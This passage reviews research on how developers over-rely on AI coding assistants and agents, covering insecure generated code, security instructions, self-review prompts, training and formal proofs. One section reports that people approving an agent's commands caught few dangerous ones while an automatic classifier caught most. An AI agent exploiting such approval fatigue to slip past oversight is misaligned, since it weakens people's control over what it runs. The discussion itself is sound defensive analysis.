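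Jointly written code was therefore only about 20% worse than human code. Perhaps developers who write part of the code check the agent's part more carefully. But Baumann and colleagues didn't assign developers to work with or without an agent, and developers may give an agent different jobs from the ones they do themselves. For example, a scanner has more to flag in a new web application than in a small change to a calculation.

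Aribe and Labastida (2026), in *The Vibe Shift in Software Engineering*, had 30 developers and students write programs by hand, with Copilot, and by describing what they wanted in conversation with an AI. The conversational method took 27% less time than writing by hand but led to more vulnerabilities. This result also points to harm, but the sample is small and the researchers relied on automated scanners to find the flaws. One scanner was CodeQL, which Asare and colleagues had rejected for their own study because it missed every vulnerability in their test samples.

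Developers' confidence may work differently with agents. *(Im)Paired Programming*, an experiment by Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), found that agents helped people finish an initial task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. Participants who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less. Participants reported that they understood the code less well, but still preferred using agents because it was quick and easy. The experiment studied understanding rather than security, but its participants were at least partly aware of what they had given up, so correcting their beliefs might not change how they work.

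## Ways to counter overreliance through tools and training

### From writing code to reviewing it

A developer who writes a function by hand makes security decisions while typing, such as whether to check a length or where to keep a password. When an assistant writes the function, the developer has to make those decisions in the prompt or during review. *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) found that engineers left security to the review and often skipped it there too.

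Bappy and colleagues interviewed 15 professional engineers and then watched 14 of them work with Google's Gemini command-line agent. The engineers could add a feature, set up a project or fix a bug. The instructions didn't mention security, although the engineers had just discussed it in the interviews. The researchers write in one place that none of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, and in another that 12 left it out. By either count, most left it out, including people who had just described the relevant risks.

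Only two engineers caught a security flaw that the task description hadn't pointed out. One, who was adding a feature for updating user profiles, noticed that the agent's code took the user's identity from the request instead of the login session, so anyone could change another person's profile by sending that person's ID. The other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and it mentioned denial-of-service attacks, which the engineer hadn't thought of.

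Bappy and colleagues had expected performance to depend on whether engineers started their careers before 2022, in 2022–2023 or later. The two successful engineers came from different groups, so the researchers conclude that career start didn't reliably predict performance. With only two successes, the study could hardly have detected a difference. Nobody had more than five years' experience, and the participant list puts two engineers with two years' experience in the pre-2022 group, which seems inconsistent with interviews that began in late 2025. Nobody in the study coded without AI, so the claim that attention has moved from writing code to reviewing it is based on what engineers said about their habits.

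Developers who distrust AI don't necessarily check its code carefully. For *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 software professionals and analyzed 190 Reddit posts and comments. The professionals generally distrusted AI suggestions, yet almost all used assistants to generate code, and many used them for security tasks such as finding vulnerabilities. They said they checked suggestions much as they would check human code, though Klemmer and colleagues warn that the professionals may have overstated this. One said they could ask ChatGPT for code in Rust, a language they barely knew, but wouldn't be able to tell whether it was correct.

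### How often developers approve what an agent does

Many coding agents ask permission before they run a command, which adds another kind of review. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these agents from more autonomous ones, where a person sees only the finished result. By then, a flaw may already have reached shared systems.

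Asking people to approve each command is a weak safeguard if they click through the requests. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe, so that rate could be reasonable, and a test with dangerous commands is more informative. The blog Hyrax reports that people in Anthropic's test caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier caught 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline.

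Anthropic used these results to justify making automatic approval the default on most of its plans, so it had an interest in the outcome. The test also concerned commands, and an insecure function may look more ordinary than a dangerous command. People do seem to read an agent's proposed plans more carefully. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work, though plans may just give them more to object to.

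### Whether better models make developers less careful

CSET asked how much automation bias worsens as models improve. Bappy and colleagues cite automation research suggesting that people trust a tool more when it performs well on average, which makes its occasional failures harder to notice. The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with this concern, but it happened as people answered more requests within a session, so it may reflect fatigue and doesn't show what effect a better model would have.

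Software can still become safer when people check less, as in the earlier example with error rates of 40% and 4%. To find the break-even point, let *e* be the share of the assistant's code that is insecure and *c* the share of that insecure code the developer catches, so that *e*(1 − *c*) ships with a flaw. If a better model lowers the error rate from *e*₁ to *e*₂ and the developer's catch rate falls from *c*₁ to *c*₂, more flawed code ships only if:

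(1 − *c*₂) ÷ (1 − *c*₁) > *e*₁ ÷ *e*₂

Someone whose catch rate falls from 17% to 5% misses 95% of errors instead of 83%, or about 1.14 times as many. A model with 13% fewer errors would make up for the lost vigilance. An expert whose catch rate falls from 90% to 45% misses 5.5 times as many, so the model would have to make less than a fifth as many errors. Complacency therefore matters most where people currently check well, such as in a team with experienced security reviewers.

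Coding agents still left more than a little for people to catch in the tests reported in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026), despite the argument that safer models and automatic review will change that. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, each built 100 web applications from instructions that didn't mention security. Automated scanners reported about 20 findings per application. Many were minor, and nobody confirmed that attackers could exploit them, but 103 high-severity findings were in code that the agents wrote themselves.

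Agents may do worse when they change existing software. Andročec cites SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 requests for new features in real open-source projects. Only 11.8% of the strongest agent's solutions were secure. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since these tests, which may do better.

Automatic review also has a mixed record. The classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did. But *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which reviewers with AI help raised more minor issues and no additional serious ones. Reviewers may spend their time on the easy problems the AI points out.

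### Warnings and security instructions

In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) studied the effects of security prompts, warnings about insecure AI suggestions, and published guidelines on password storage. They gave 76 freelance developers a password-storage task under four conditions. In three of them, the researchers had rigged a ChatGPT-like assistant to suggest MD5, the outdated method from the earlier example of an error of commission.

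These measures improved security awareness. Yet 32% of the developers who were warned that the AI's recommendation was insecure still accepted a weak solution, mistakenly believing it was secure, and many said they were confident in their choice. If the four groups were equal in size and only one received the warning, 32% would be six of 19 people, so the true share could be much higher or lower. Still, a warning clearly doesn't always correct a developer's belief that a method is safe.

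Telling developers what to protect seems to help more. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) asked 80 freelancers to write the code that registers new users. They randomly told some to store passwords securely, some to use an AI tool, some to do both and some to do neither. Everyone was free to use AI. The researchers scored the password storage from 0 to 7:

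| Instruction | First submission left passwords in plain text | Average score of first submission |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 1.3 |
| Use an AI tool | 17 of 20 | 0.3 |
| Store passwords securely | 3 of 20 | 4.0 |
| Do both | 6 of 20 | 3.3 |

A one-sentence security instruction made a large and statistically significant difference in whether developers stored passwords securely, whether or not the researchers also told them to use AI. Developers didn't seem to realize how much they needed the instruction. Of the 40 who received it, 31 said they would have stored passwords securely without it, but 32 of the 40 who didn't receive it first submitted passwords in plain text.

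A reminder after submission also worked. Yardim and colleagues asked everyone whose code stored passwords in plain text to store them securely, and 35 of the 41 sent in a new version. Some of those who refused thought their passwords were already safe because they had used Base64, an encoding anyone can reverse.

The instruction named exactly what needed protection. A manager who asks for secure passwords may still get a page that lets another website send requests in a user's name, because nobody mentioned that risk.

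### Putting the instructions in the tool

Developers could save security instructions in a file that the assistant reads at the start of every task, so they wouldn't have to remember to ask for secure code. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) recommends this and advises keeping the instructions short and specific.

To measure the effect of such instructions, Andročec had the two agents build the same 100 applications again with one added paragraph of security requirements, such as strong password hashing, checks on user input and limits on what each user can access. Scanner findings fell by about 35%, and high-severity findings in the agents' own code fell from 103 to 54. Most of the overall improvement came from standard settings, such as security headers and safer cookies.

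As a side effect, the paragraph roughly doubled the number of outside packages the agents chose, from about three per application to more than six. High-severity notices about known flaws in packages rose from 198 to 344. The rate per package didn't rise, but there were more packages to keep up to date. Agents also added login features to applications that had no users, apparently because the requirements mentioned passwords and sessions.

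A developer who reads only the new code wouldn't see these flaws, because they are in packages that other packages depend on. Naming suitable packages in the instructions might help. Twelve applications used alternatives that did the same jobs without the flawed components, and none of these applications had a high-severity notice. But Andročec didn't randomly assign the packages, so the idea is promising but unproven.

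Standing instructions may also help less in existing projects, where earlier developers have already chosen the settings. On SusVibes, even hints about the vulnerability didn't solve the problem.

### Making developers think before they see the answer

Cognitive forcing means making people think for themselves before they rely on advice, often by having them decide before they see it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several versions with people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. With cognitive forcing, people followed wrong AI advice less often than when the AI simply explained its recommendations, but they disliked the versions that worked best.

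Before showing the assistant's code for a file-upload function, a coding tool could require the developer to list the checks the function needs. The developer could then notice that the code lets users overwrite other files, even if the assistant never mentions the danger. This would help only developers who know enough to list a check against overwriting.

*Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) tested a related idea by asking 138 developers to write code that stores a password. Half of them were asked to first write a specification of how they would do it. The specification slightly improved security, but many developers still stored the password insecurely. Because the experiment didn't involve AI, it can't show whether writing a specification would stop someone from accepting an assistant's bad suggestion.

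Any step that frequently interrupts developers may also lose its effect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The falling catch rate in Anthropic's test is consistent with this, but it concerns permission requests for commands. The MD5 experiment used a single task, so it can't show how developers would respond after many warnings about insecure code. Tools would probably work better if they warned developers only about serious problems instead of attaching a warning to every suggestion.

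### Asking the assistant for a security review

Developers can also ask the assistant to check its own work. Mousavi and colleagues tested this after their main experiment, in which no developer wrote a fully secure solution. They reopened 38 of the participants' chats with Copilot and added one request: "Please review the code and improve it based on security best practices."

On the SSL/TLS task, Copilot fixed 13 of the 14 cases where the code used an outdated or unspecified protocol version, and the one program that accepted any certificate. It added the missing server name check in only 42% of cases and recommended it in 45% of the rest, so in roughly a third of cases it neither fixed the flaw nor mentioned it.

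The review helped less with the OAuth programs. Copilot warned against storing secret keys in the code but couldn't fix the problem, because the developers had already put the keys there. For access tokens, it suggested hidden files or stricter file permissions, which wouldn't stop an attacker with full control of the computer. It didn't flag three other missing protections, including the one that stops an attacker from using an intercepted login code.

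Adding one sentence takes almost no effort, so developers have little reason to skip it. But they may treat the reply as complete. A developer who sees Copilot fix the protocol version may feel more confident about a program that still never checks the server's name. The earlier file-upload example showed the same error of omission.

The researchers sent these requests themselves, so the results don't show what developers would do with the answers. During the main experiment, one participant asked Copilot for a security review of a working OAuth program. Copilot recommended safer storage for credentials, but the participant finished the task without making the change. The test also used GPT-4o, and a newer model might find more problems.

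### Training developers

Training could help with flaws that tools don't report. Glas, Nirschl and colleagues, in *Insecure by design?* (2026), recommend that developers learn the limits of AI tools, keep up with new threats and write prompts with security in mind. The advice is sensible, but they didn't test whether developers who follow it write safer code.

They also cite Klemmer and colleagues as evidence that developers are worse at finding flaws in AI code than they believe. That study used interviews and Reddit posts, so it didn't measure how many flaws anyone found. The experiments described earlier support this claim better because they compared developers' confidence with their code.

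Developers' opinions of a course are also poor evidence of its effect, because they can find it useful and still write the same flaws afterward. *Enabling Secure Coding* (2025) examined generative AI as a way to teach secure coding and used a survey to collect developers' views. Researchers would have to grade the developers' code to find out whether the teaching works.

Indirect evidence suggests that general training may not be enough. Security experience made no difference among Jost and colleagues' participants who worked without AI, and it did little to help the specialists in Oh and colleagues' experiment. The engineer who caught the profile flaw had only about two years' experience but knew that the server must check who is making a request. Training developers to find particular flaws in AI-written code seems more promising than a general warning to be skeptical, especially if they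 practice on examples. They would still be exposed to flaws that the training didn't cover.

### Who should do the checking

The disagreement is partly about who is responsible. Glas and colleagues consider human awareness and oversight essential, and Klemmer and colleagues advise developers to check every AI suggestion carefully. Bappy and colleagues place more of the blame on the tools, which encourage people to describe what a program should do and leave security for later. They want tools to ask about security requirements in sensitive tasks and review the code automatically, and they want employers to provide shared prompts and review checklists.

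Earlier proposals also called for changes by people other than individual developers. Perry and colleagues suggested that assistants could add security requirements to users' prompts, and that library makers should choose secure default settings. In the CSET brief, Ji and colleagues called for shared responsibility and argued that benchmarks for coding models should measure security.

There is a good practical argument for putting more of the work on tools. The developers who depend most on an assistant may know the least about security, so they are poorly placed to correct it. A safe default protects them even if they never think about the problem. The difficulty is that tools handle some flaws much better than others. The table compares the C function that copies a message without checking its length with the feature that lets anyone edit another user's profile:

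| Safeguard | Copying without a length check | Editing another user's profile |
|---|---|---|
| Secure default | A language that checks lengths automatically prevents the overwrite | A framework can supply the logged-in user's identity, but the code may ignore it |
| Built-in scanner | Can often recognize the pattern | May see nothing wrong, because some programs let administrators edit any profile |
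| Machine-checked proof | Can rule out the overwrite for every input the proof covers | Works only if someone has stated who may edit what |
| Trained reviewer | Can catch it, but may overlook one missing line | Can catch it by asking who should have access |

Relying on a developer's attention makes little sense for flaws like the missing length check. Scanners require less attention, but they can also miss flaws, as CodeQL did in a study by Asare and colleagues. A machine-checked proof that a program has a stated property gives stronger assurance, because a computer verifies each step.

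Formal proofs of security properties used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude wrote such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs in the libraries. A separate program checks each proof, so developers don't have to trust Claude's judgment that it is correct.

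The developer still has to understand what the proof covers. The proofs for one library for RISC-V chips show that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size, as long as the programs do only one thing at a time. The proofs don't cover larger inputs or who can read the data. A program could be proven memory-safe and still let anyone edit another user's profile. To prove that it doesn't, someone first has to specify that users may edit only their own profiles.
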